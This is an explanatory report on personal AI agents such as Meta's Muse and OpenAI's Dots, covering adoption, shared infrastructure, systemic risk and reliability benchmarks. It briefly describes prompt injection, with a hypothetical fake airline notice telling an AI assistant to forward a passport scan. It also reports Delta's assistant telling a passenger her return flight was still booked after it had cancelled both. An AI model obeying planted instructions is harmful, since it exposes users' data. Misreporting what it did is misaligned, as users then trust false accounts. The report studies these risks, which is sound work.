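# Personal AI Agents as Shared Infrastructure: Reliability and the Systemic Risk of Delegation

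## What is a personal AI agent, and when does it count as infrastructure?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person, using the logins, tools and permissions that person has given it. It can book travel, buy goods, send messages and manage accounts. These products are recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents for home and office, 24 of which had launched or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Many agents run on the same few AI models and online services, so a single fault can affect many people at once. How much that matters depends on how far people rely on agents, how often agents go wrong, and whether they do so at the same time.

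Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to act on it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that everyday instructions don't specify the method, so the agent also decides how to do the work and how to report on it afterwards. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a legal proposal, describes delegation to an agent as permission that the user can revoke, that never exceeds the user's own privileges, and that leaves the user as the account holder.

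Two older kinds of software, chatbots and fixed automation, resemble personal AI agents. A chatbot produces text and leaves any action to the reader. Fixed automation, such as a nightly script, does act, but its designers chose the steps beforehand. Tang and Saadé (2026) observe in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that people could mostly list older automation's possible actions and failures at the design stage. Nobody can write that list for an agent, because it selects its tools and intermediate steps during the task. When an airline cancels a flight, a chatbot can suggest alternatives, and a fixed rule can move every passenger to the next departure with a free seat. An agent can read the cancellation notice, check the passenger's calendar, choose a flight and buy it.

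The line between agents and other software is blurry in practice. Staufer and colleagues set a fairly low bar for agents, requiring them to manage at least three tool uses without step-by-step instructions and to be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. Some products sold as agents follow a largely predefined path. Others answer questions and take actions in the same chat window, so a user may not realise which requests will have consequences outside it.

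### One task, from instruction to confirmation

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's evening flight and she tells her agent to get her home by noon tomorrow for no more than $400. Companies have already built every part of the chain her request would pass through.

Her instruction goes first to the agent software, which the provider (the company running the service) has built around a trained AI model. The software adds what it has stored about her, perhaps her home airport and a dislike of tight connections, and a list of the available tools. It sends all of this to the underlying model, which chooses the agent's actions. The model might first output a command to search her inbox for the cancellation notice. The software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command. This loop continues until the task is finished or needs her decision.

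According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent runs those commands on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that holds the user's data and keeps working after the app closes. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the machine has its own web browser, which the user can watch. A separate program on the machine must approve anything the agent sends to the internet.

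The agent reaches her email, her calendar and the airlines' fares through connectors, software that lets it read from or act in another service. Many connectors follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, which 20 of the 30 agents in the Index support. The travel technology company Sabre has launched a connector of this kind for flights and hotels. One suggested use, according to the travel trade outlet PhocusWire, is an agent that waits on hold with an airline during a disruption and then handles the same-day rebooking and payment. Where no connector exists, an agent can use the airline's website in its browser, clicking and typing as a person would.

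This layer is awkward for two reasons. First, airlines and hotels built their systems separately over decades, prices change by the minute, and cancellation rules often exist only as ordinary prose, as The Business Times' *Last to board* explains. Second, connectors create a security risk because they bring in text written by strangers, which a model may fail to distinguish from its user's wishes. Prompt injection is text in a message, page or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* lists emails, documents and web pages as carriers. In the traveller's case, a fake airline notice could contain a line telling any AI assistant to forward her passport scan.

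Once the model has chosen a flight, the software stops and shows her the price. This is a sensible place for a check because a fare search is easy to repeat, but buying a nonrefundable ticket is hard to undo. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that actions with irreversible effects, such as sending an email, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting it.

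Another company then handles the payment. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a real purchase in which the customer confirmed the flight and fare in the conversation. Mastercard's system linked that approval to the transaction, so a payment with different details would have failed. The agent never saw the card number. The payments company Stripe offers a similar arrangement in which the user approves the total and, at shops outside Stripe's network, the agent receives a single-use virtual card limited to that purchase.

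The last layer is the airline, which either takes the payment and issues the ticket or refuses to. Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026) reported that on November 11, 2026, United Airlines barred other companies' agents from making reservations for its customers, on the grounds that they could expose account details and make unintended purchases. An agent therefore needs the airline's acceptance as well as the traveller's permission.

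The airline's records also determine whether the task succeeded. In August 2026, a passenger asked Delta's AI assistant to cancel her outbound flight and keep her return. The assistant replied that the return was still booked, but the refund record she posted listed both flights, according to View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026). This is one passenger's account and involves the airline's own assistant, but a personal agent could make the same error, since a model writes its closing message and the ticket is an entry in another company's database. A reliable agent would check the reservation in the airline's records before telling the traveller that she has a seat.

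### Which layers other people share

From the traveller's side this looks like a private errand. Very little of the machinery is private.

| Layer | Who else uses it |
|---|---|
| User | Nobody: the instruction, permissions and stored preferences are hers |
| Agent software | All customers of the same provider |
| Underlying model | All customers of the same provider, and often customers of its competitors |
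| Cloud computer | Each user has a separate virtual machine, but the machines run in the same provider's cloud |
| Connectors | Users of any agent that relies on the same connector |
| Payment service | Users of competing agents: Stripe also handles payments for Grok Bot and Instinct |
| Airline | All its passengers, with or without agents |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the private part an agent instance, meaning the model and its supporting software as set up for one user, with that user's history, tools and memory. Keeping instances apart protects privacy, because one person's agent cannot read another's files. It does much less for reliability, because a model that tends to misread overnight arrival dates will do so in every instance that uses it, even if each runs on a separate virtual machine.

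The most striking overlap between agents is in the models they use. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and the researchers warn that a price change, an outage or a decline in safety at one developer could affect many products at once. Their count is an imperfect guide to personal agents today because it stops at the end of 2025 and 13 of the 30 products are business platforms. Nine of the 30 let customers choose between model suppliers, which offers some protection. Meta, whose agent came later, uses its own model. That adds some variety across the market, but Muse users still all depend on the same model.

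### A test for infrastructure

Something can be widely shared without being infrastructure. If an online game with millions of players goes down for an evening, the players do something else.

In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) argued that one should ask when something is infrastructure, and for whom. A cook relies on the water supply to make dinner without thinking about it, while a plumber sees it as something to fix. They listed eight features of infrastructure, including that it reaches beyond a single event or place, is embedded in other social and technical arrangements, and tends to go unnoticed until it breaks down. Their ethnographic study followed a computer system meant to link about 1,400 biologists who studied a small worm. Most of the people they interviewed liked the system, but most had not signed on and some turned to the early World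 Wide Web instead, which shows that people can like a system without coming to depend on it.

In *Infrastructure*, the legal scholar Brett Frischmann (2012) takes an economic approach, asking what drives demand for resources such as roads and communication networks. A later restatement on the blog Notice & Comment describes infrastructure as a shared means to many ends and an input into other activities. Most people want a road for what it lets them do, and much of its value comes from what other people build on top of it. The definition's weakness is its breadth, since on Frischmann's account ideas can qualify as well as bridges. Benkler (2013), in a largely admiring review titled *Commons and Growth*, called the definition "extremely expansive".

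Together the two approaches suggest a narrower working test. A service is infrastructure for a group of people when:

1. many of them share it;
2. many of their other activities depend on it;
3. they have no good substitute at short notice; and
4. they notice it mainly when it breaks.

The first two conditions come mainly from Frischmann, and the fourth from Star and Ruhleder. Neither work formally requires the third, but it is necessary for studying failures because a service that people can replace within an hour does limited damage when it stops.

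Electricity clearly counts as infrastructure. Whole regions share a grid, nearly everything else runs on it, few households have a generator, and people tend to think about it only during blackouts. Email also counts, although it is easier to substitute. Someone whose email is down can telephone, and because different companies' email systems exchange messages, one company's failure leaves the rest working. But a person cannot quickly give up an address that their bank, employer and airline all use to send notices.

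A personal agent meets the first condition because its users share most of the layers beneath it. Whether it meets the second depends on how people use it. For the traveller with the cancelled flight, the agent is still a convenience that nothing else relies on.

On the third condition, agents still seem to have good substitutes for now. In a test for Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, Google's Gemini agent took 21 minutes to find a $767 flight, and Meta's Muse found a fare $138 lower in three minutes. Google's ordinary AI search found the lower fare in under ten seconds, though the writer then had to book it by hand. In *AI travel agents?*, the journalist John Thornhill recounts how war in the Middle East stopped his flight home from New Zealand in March 2026. He failed with online travel agencies, then bought tickets on Air Canada's own website. These are only two people's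 experiences, but in both a working alternative was easily available.

The agent does worst on the fourth condition, fading into the background, because it keeps asking for permission. The Gemini agent stopped for passenger details and again before paying. On this evidence, a personal agent is for most people a shared convenience that depends on infrastructure such as cloud computing and card payments, rather than infrastructure itself.

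That could change without any new invention. An agent becomes less noticeable each time its provider removes an approval step for convenience, and harder to replace each time a company closes a phone line or simple web form because it assumes everyone has an agent. The change may also come much sooner for some people than for others. Star and Ruhleder noted that the internet does not support a blind person's communication without a Braille terminal. Similarly, someone who cannot manage an airline's website unaided may come to depend on an agent while a neighbour still treats it as a toy. This is conjecture, but it follows from treating infrastructure as a relation between a service and its users.

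Chan and colleagues use "agent infrastructure" to mean technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world, such as ways to identify an agent or reverse its actions. They explicitly exclude the memory and cloud computing that an agent needs to run. They compare agents to drivers and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts. This section instead asks whether agents are themselves infrastructure. In the same comparison, that means asking what would happen to a town that relies on the drivers if they all stayed home or all took the same wrong turn one morning.

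### Systemic risk and its four routes

That sort of failure is a systemic risk, meaning that it could harm a large part of a system at once, beyond the user or firm where it began. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) traces the term to finance, where it refers to the possible collapse of a whole market or financial system. Even an improbable event of this kind can deserve attention because of its extent. The study covers only harms that arise when AI systems interact, which is too narrow for personal agents because a faulty update can harm a million users whose agents never interact.

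Size and timing matter separately from the error rate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a million people each delegate one task a day, and each task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong.

If the errors are unrelated, about 1,000 tasks fail each day. The total varies little from day to day (the standard deviation is about 32), so it nearly always falls between 900 and 1,100. Companies can hire staff to handle that many complaints, and insurers can price the risk.

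If the errors instead share one source, which causes no failures on 999 days out of 1,000 and makes every task fail on the remaining day, the average is still 1,000 failures a day, and each user still faces the same 1 in 1,000 chance. But the failures now arrive a million at a time, about once every three years. A help desk that clears 1,100 cases a day would need almost two and a half years to work through them. An individual user's experience could not distinguish the two situations, and neither could a test that measures only an agent's average error rate.

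Real services lie somewhere between these extremes, and widespread harm can come about in four ways:

- **Common cause:** one shared fault, such as a model error or a bad update, makes many agents fail in the same way.
- **Congestion:** many agents, each making a reasonable choice for its own user, go after the same limited resource at the same time, such as the last seats out of a closed airport.
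- **Contagion:** a fault passes from one agent to another through messages, files or stored memory.
- **Loss of service:** the agents stop working while people are relying on them.

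## How much do people already depend on personal agents?

Several million people use Meta's agent Muse every week, and none of them had it before September 2026. Companies and market researchers have published a fair amount about how many people sign up for such agents, but very little about what those people would struggle to do without one, which is what matters for dependence.

### From chat assistants to always-on agents

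An always-on agent can respond to typed requests like a chat assistant, but it can also start work on a schedule or when an email arrives. Hobbyists were the first to use a version of these agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular with programmers in early 2026, runs on a computer the user controls and takes instructions through messaging apps. People install it themselves, so no company has a full count of its users.

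Meta brought personal agents to the general public in the United States on September 8, 2026, with Muse, which is free for most uses and designed for people with no technical experience. Users can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Muse launched in Canada ten days later (Blake, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*, 2026), in Japan on October 23 (ASCII.jp, *無料アプリ1位のAIエージェント「Muse」がすごい！*, 2026), and in Mexico, Australia and the UK in November. British users must be adults and must approve every purchase, but they can let Muse take some other steps without asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts (Meta, *Muse Now Available in the UK*, 2026).

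When OpenAI launched its Dots agents on September 29, only subscribers to its higher-priced Pro, Business and Enterprise plans could have one, according to Fried's *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (2026). On December 2 the company began opening Dots to everyone on the $20-a-month Plus plan and to subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that OpenAI gave no date for free accounts. Dots can book restaurants, order groceries and draft emails, and Plus subscribers in the United States can authorise purchases through ChatGPT's wallet, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Business Standard reported that a Dot needs its user's explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data.

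Anthropic has been more cautious. Claude Duet, which it unveiled in October, has a waiting list open only to paying subscribers in the United States. Anthropic acknowledges that Duet is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* notes that Duet cannot trade stocks or move money between accounts, even if the user approves. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) lists Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's xAI, among Duet's competitors. The start-up Instinct offers a free assistant, for now, that people can message on WhatsApp, according to Mint.

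### What the user counts measure

The adoption figures measure different things. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* used Meta's internal data from around October 1. UA.News' *Meta's Muse reached 10.2 million US downloads in 40 days* reports estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reports what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October. The OpenAI figures come from the company's developer event on September 29.

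| Product | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Over 3 million | People who give it at least one prompt a week | The Information |
| Muse | Over 4 million | People who use it in any way at least once a week, including the 3 million | The Information |
| Muse | 10.2 million | US downloads in the first 40 days (estimate) | UA.News |
| Muse | 2.5 million | People who used it on October 16 (estimate) | UA.News |
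| Muse | Over 10 million | People in the US and Canada who have set up an account | Global News |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 35 million | Weekly users | Business Standard |
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion | Weekly users | Business Standard |

Around October 1, Muse had about one weekly prompting user for every 400 weekly users of ChatGPT. The comparison is a little unfair because Muse was three weeks old and available in only two countries. OpenAI's figure of 35 million users is much larger, but it covers Codex, which is mainly a programming tool, and ChatGPT Work, which is for research, documents and other office tasks. It doesn't measure use of Dots, which launched the day OpenAI announced the figure. OpenAI's June figure of 5 million users covered Codex alone, so the two figures don't show sevenfold growth.

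The closest available figure for the number of Dot users is an upper limit. Only paying ChatGPT subscribers can have a Dot, and RTTNews puts the number of those subscribers at more than 100 million. The number who have created one could be far lower.

Sensor Tower's estimate of 2.5 million daily Muse users looks fairly solid. Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* separately reported Zuckerberg's statement that around 25% of users engage with Muse every day, which comes to 2.5 million if Muse has 10 million users.

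Downloads are a much poorer guide, because people can install an app without coming to rely on it. Sensor Tower estimated that 30% of Americans who installed Muse were still using it after seven days and only 23% after fourteen, though the two-week average for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok was lower still, at 16%. Muse took up 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October, and some of those who stopped using it had probably tried it only because they kept seeing adverts.

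Evidence from November and December is thinner. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week: Meta's AI Success Comes With a Catch*, an investor newsletter from December 4, still used October's figure of 10 million, although Muse had opened in several more countries by then. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated in November that 27% of Claude's American users and 16% of ChatGPT's had used Muse in the previous 30 days. It also found that people who installed Muse in September were more likely to stay for four weeks than typical new users of ChatGPT or Claude, though retention may have been lower among those who installed it in October. These estimates deserve some caution because Head Topics' *Apptopiaデータ分析* (2026), which relays them, wrongly names Anthropic as Muse's developer.

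### What people hand over

Zuckerberg told investors that shopping is the most common use of Muse, followed by personal productivity and connections to services such as email and calendars. News reports differ on the spending figures. Asianet Newsable wrote that more than a quarter of users average over $200 a purchase. According to Marketing Brew's *Meta's Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*, over a quarter of users have shopped with Muse, and the average purchase is above $200. Marketing Brew's version seems more likely, and Banyan Hill's is much the same. Neither version shows how often people buy through Muse or how much of their shopping they do with it.

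Survey data suggest that people are more willing to ask ChatGPT for shopping advice than to have it make the purchase. In a survey by the retail software company Feedvisor, cited by Marketing Brew, more than 15% of consumers said they use ChatGPT to research products and 10% said they use it to buy them.

Companies' own examples are more ambitious. Meta suggests that Muse can chase a refund, renew car insurance and keep track of the school calendar. International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses* reports executives' claims that Muse negotiated a cable bill down by $85 a month and that small businesses using it save one to three hours a day. These examples show what Meta hopes people will delegate, but not how many people try to delegate such tasks or how often Muse completes them successfully.

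Individual users' stories are more mixed. The ASCII.jp writer had Muse check local buses and trains, and asked for a list of nearby events suitable for a three-year-old every Saturday. Muse also closed the writer's old Evernote account, asking for approval before the irreversible last step. One user told Mint that his Instinct assistant spotted a tax notice in his email, asked for his credentials and dealt with the notice. Another asked an assistant called Faff to arrange a courier, and ended up with bookings on three platforms and a delivery worker pleading with him to stop the AI's constant phone calls. Most of Mint's interviewees work in technology or invest in it, so they are probably more enthusiastic about agents than the average user.

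The Saturday list matters more for dependence than the Evernote account does. Once Muse has closed an account, the user no longer needs the agent for that. With a standing task like the list, she gets out of the habit of checking for herself and may not find out if the agent misses something. Agents increasingly do this kind of monitoring. Duet, for example, can check a user's email and calendar every few hours, according to The Indian Express. None of the adoption figures shows how many people have set up standing tasks.

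### How convenience could become dependence

An agent built into an app people already use all day can reach users who would never have looked for one. Muse works in WhatsApp, and it connects automatically to a user's Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts if she has linked them in Meta's account settings. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has turned on access to Dots by default for Enterprise customers and added iPhone widgets and text messaging. But people still have to sign up for Muse or create a Dot. Apple and Google control the phones themselves, but in October Siri AI and Gemini Spark lacked many of Muse's abilities, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta's Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. There is good evidence that companies are making agents easy to reach, but it is only an expectation that people will come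 to depend on whichever agent is nearest.

Accumulated memory could make an agent harder to leave. Someone who has spent a year telling an agent about her family's allergies, her preferred seats and her difficult landlord would have to start again with a competitor. Muse's users can view and edit what it remembers. Engadget found that Dots' users cannot delete single memories and must delete the whole Dot to clear them. Neither arrangement in itself lets users move their memories to another agent.

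It is plausible that memory already keeps people from leaving, but nobody has measured this effect. Zuckerberg told investors that the earliest adopters' retention improves the longer they use Muse, but the same pattern would appear if people who disliked it left early. The Apptopia estimates suggest weaker lock-in, since many people seem to use two assistants at once.

There is better evidence about connected accounts. Zuckerberg said that Plaid, a company that links apps to people's bank accounts, had never seen similar activity on its connector with any other service, according to Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios*. This is Meta's account of what a business partner told it, and it gives no figure. One of Mint's interviewees, whose referral had brought 177 people to Instinct, still refuses to give AI tools any of his credentials, and Global News reports that some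 enterprises restrict Muse's access over security concerns. Connecting an account also adds more to the damage a faulty agent could cause than to the difficulty of giving the agent up, because the owner can still log in directly.

Businesses could deepen people's dependence on agents by redesigning their services around them, and some have begun to adapt. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) describes agreements that make it easier for Muse to use the apps and websites of Marks & Spencer, Currys, Sainsbury's and easyJet. Infobae's *Muse, la IA de Meta, llega a México para hacer tareas* (2026) lists Mexican partners including the delivery service Rappi and the department store Liverpool, with some features due after launch. Amazon, however, blocked Muse from its shopping site, citing privacy and security risks, and United Airlines has barred other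 companies' agents from making bookings.

So far the partners are adding access for agents while keeping the existing routes for people. The pressure to go further is mostly a forecast. Zuckerberg wants a "Muse network" that becomes more valuable as more people and businesses join, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) cites a survey in which 62% of American consumers expected to shop with AI agents at least occasionally within two years. If businesses closed the older routes, even people who never wanted an agent would need one. That makes this the most worrying of the possible changes, although it has the least evidence.

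### Are personal agents infrastructure yet?

Muse clearly has enough users to count as widely shared, and Dots may follow now that Plus subscribers can have one. It is much less clear that many of those users' other activities depend on an agent. The users most likely to depend on one are small-business owners who let Muse deal with customers and track stock, but the evidence for them comes from Meta.

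Most people also still have substitutes, since they can shop on a retailer's website, read their own email or try a competing agent. The adoption figures do not identify users who lack those options.

Agents are becoming somewhat less noticeable. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said in December that its Dots had become less likely to ask for permission a user had already given. Muse's users can approve some kinds of steps in advance. Agents still interrupt users for purchases, and shopping is the most common use of Muse.

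On this evidence, personal agents meet the test's condition of wide sharing and are getting closer to going unnoticed, but they do not yet meet the other two conditions for most people. Eric Schmitt, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that it was "too soon to tell" how widely and deeply consumers would adopt shopping by agent, and the same caution applies to dependence more generally. Providers could improve the data without much difficulty by publishing how many users have standing tasks and, after an interruption, asking those users which tasks went undone and how long it took to find another way.

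## How reliably do agents carry out delegated tasks?

A standing task, such as compiling a list of children's events every Saturday, demands more of an agent than a one-off task such as closing an account, because the agent has to get it right every week. An average success rate is a poor guide to whether it will. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of the tasks people give them. The first fails the same 10% of tasks every time, perhaps those involving a hotel loyalty scheme, and completes the rest. The second can do every kind of task but has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt.

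If each agent attempts 1,000 varied tasks once, both will succeed at about 900, but their users will have very different experiences. The first agent's user soon learns to book her loyalty stays herself, and if the Saturday list is among the tasks her agent can do, it will be right every week. The second agent's user has no such pattern to learn. Her list has a 90% chance of being right in any one week, a 35% chance ten weeks running, and less than a 1% chance all year.

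The second agent's one advantage is that trying again usually works. If the first agent always fails a task, retrying wastes time, and the task will also fail for anyone else who delegates it to that agent.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures capture this difference. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at the same task. Pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k attempts. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then for a single task:

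- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

The score for a set of tasks is the average over those tasks. With five attempts, the two hypothetical agents come out like this:

| Agent | Average success rate | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 10% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails any task 10% of the time | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

Pass@k suits work in which failed attempts do no harm and someone can recognise a good result. A programmer can have an agent write five versions of some code, test each one and keep one that passes. The measure overstates the reliability of an agent that spends money. If an agent buys two wrong flights and then the right one, pass@3 counts a success even though the traveller has paid for three tickets.

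Real agents fall somewhere between the two hypothetical ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives an example from software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With enough attempts, its pass@k on these tasks would approach two thirds and its pass^k would approach one third. Its average success rate would lie between these two figures, but neither could be worked out from it.

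### How Princeton researchers tested reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton University, is the most thorough attempt to measure these differences. It borrows ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and divides reliability into four dimensions, measured with twelve metrics.

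| Dimension | What a user would want to know | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Will the agent do the same again if I repeat the task? | Success or failure; kinds of action; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Will it cope if something small changes? | Accuracy after tool faults, after changes to data formats or tools, and after rewording of the instruction |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Calibration; discrimination; a score that combines the two |
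| Safety | How bad are its mistakes? | How often it breaks a rule; how serious the violations are |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. An agent with good discrimination reports higher confidence on the tasks it completes than on those it fails. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and completes 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

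The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA's 165 tasks for a general assistant involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the 26 verified ones.

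Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's output, so the remaining variation came from sources such as the load on the provider's servers. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, injected faults into the agents' tools with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and tool names. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another AI model judged whether the agent had broken any rules, which adds some uncertainty to the safety results.

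To score outcome consistency, they took the share of runs that succeeded on each task, p, calculated (2p − 1)², and averaged the results over all tasks:

- If p = 1, the task scores 1² = 1.
- If p = 0.8, it scores 0.6² = 0.36.
- If p = 0.5, it scores 0² = 0.

A task that the agent fails once in five runs loses almost two thirds of its score. A task that the agent fails every time also scores 1, because its results are perfectly consistent. In the earlier example, the agent that always fails the same tasks would score 1, and the agent that fails any task 10% of the time would score 0.64.

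Five runs are a small sample, however. They cannot split evenly between success and failure, and sometimes they split four to one by luck. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would therefore have an average consistency score of about 0.2 in this experiment, although its true consistency is 0.

Anyone comparing published figures should check which version they come from. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, the original formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same result. A task with four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36, so the first version made agents look less consistent than they were. The revision also blocked three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including finding a copy online.

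### What improved and what lagged

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Among the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast arises because an agent that usually fails can still be consistent, so reliability scores start high and have less room to rise. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of ten of the other 14 agents. The separate metrics are more informative than the overall score.

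Recent models were noticeably better calibrated and better at following rules. Most agents also handled faulty tools well, and 12 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy. They had more trouble when the researchers reworded a request, keeping between 76% and 96% of their accuracy, although the newest models did modestly better than older ones. This might surprise a user who expects trouble when an airline's system times out, but not when she writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

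Outcome consistency lagged, and even the newest models did not reliably improve it on both sets of tasks. The dashboard's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score about 0.87 if four-fifths of its tasks had the same result in all five runs and the rest had a different result in one run. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but vary the order, which could matter to someone whose agent sometimes checks her calendar before paying and sometimes afterwards. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

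Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models got worse. A score of 0.5 means that an agent's confidence is no better than chance at separating its successes from its failures. The dashboard's scores run from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has one of the two lowest. A user of that agent would get the most tasks done but would have almost no help from it in spotting the ones that went wrong.

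Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured customer-service tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. If so, the GAIA result is more worrying for personal agents, because people give them all kinds of tasks.

The researchers left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide rare catastrophic harm. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would lose very little of its score. They calculated safety separately, as 1 minus the product of how often violations occur and their average severity. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1.

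Even this separate score can hide how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. The agent ranked second on the dashboard has a safety score of 0.97, but it broke a rule in roughly 6% of tasks, with an average severity of about medium. On τ-bench, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which are among the mistakes that people who let an agent shop for them have most reason to fear.

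In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so later models may have done better on the measures that lagged. The study also did not test Meta's models, which power Muse, and it ran each model with simple agent software rather than inside a finished product. A product could be more reliable than these scores suggest if its provider adds checks, or less reliable if it uses a poorly built connector.

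### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

Reliability is worth measuring separately because two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. One might fail on a known set of tasks, for example, while the other fails unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would make separate measurement unnecessary, since it would be perfectly consistent and its user would need no warning of failures. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

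The consistency formula implies that an agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is its score when every task has the same chance of success. At 80% accuracy, the level of the best agent on the dashboard, this minimum is only 0.36, and at 99% it is 0.96. The objection therefore becomes much stronger for consistency as agents approach perfect accuracy. It remains weak for safety, because an agent that fails one task in 100 might mislabel a file or send a passport scan to a stranger, and its accuracy would be the same in either case.

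A good result can also go out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence, and that the evidence may no longer hold when someone changes the model, the instructions or a tool. Providers can change the software behind personal agents at any time, so a high score in June may not describe the agent a person is using in December, even if the app looks the same.

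### How long a task can an agent finish?

Many discussions of AI progress rely on METR's measurements of how long a task agents can complete. METR pays skilled people to carry out tasks, records how long they take, and runs each agent on every task six times. It then fits a curve that relates the human time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Both horizons refer to how long the work takes a person, and agents usually finish several times faster.

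In August 2026, the newest model on METR's page was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, puts its 50% horizon at 16 hours, the point above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus shortened the horizon by about three quarters.

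The drop was steeper for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR has since added tasks and corrected a mistake in its calculations, so the two models' figures are not strictly comparable.

Newer models can probably handle longer tasks than these. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 20 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Measurements on the longest tasks were already uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

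METR does not publish a 99% horizon, although that would interest most users more. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. In a set of 100 tasks, a single wrong answer key would cause the one failure that a 99% success rate allows.

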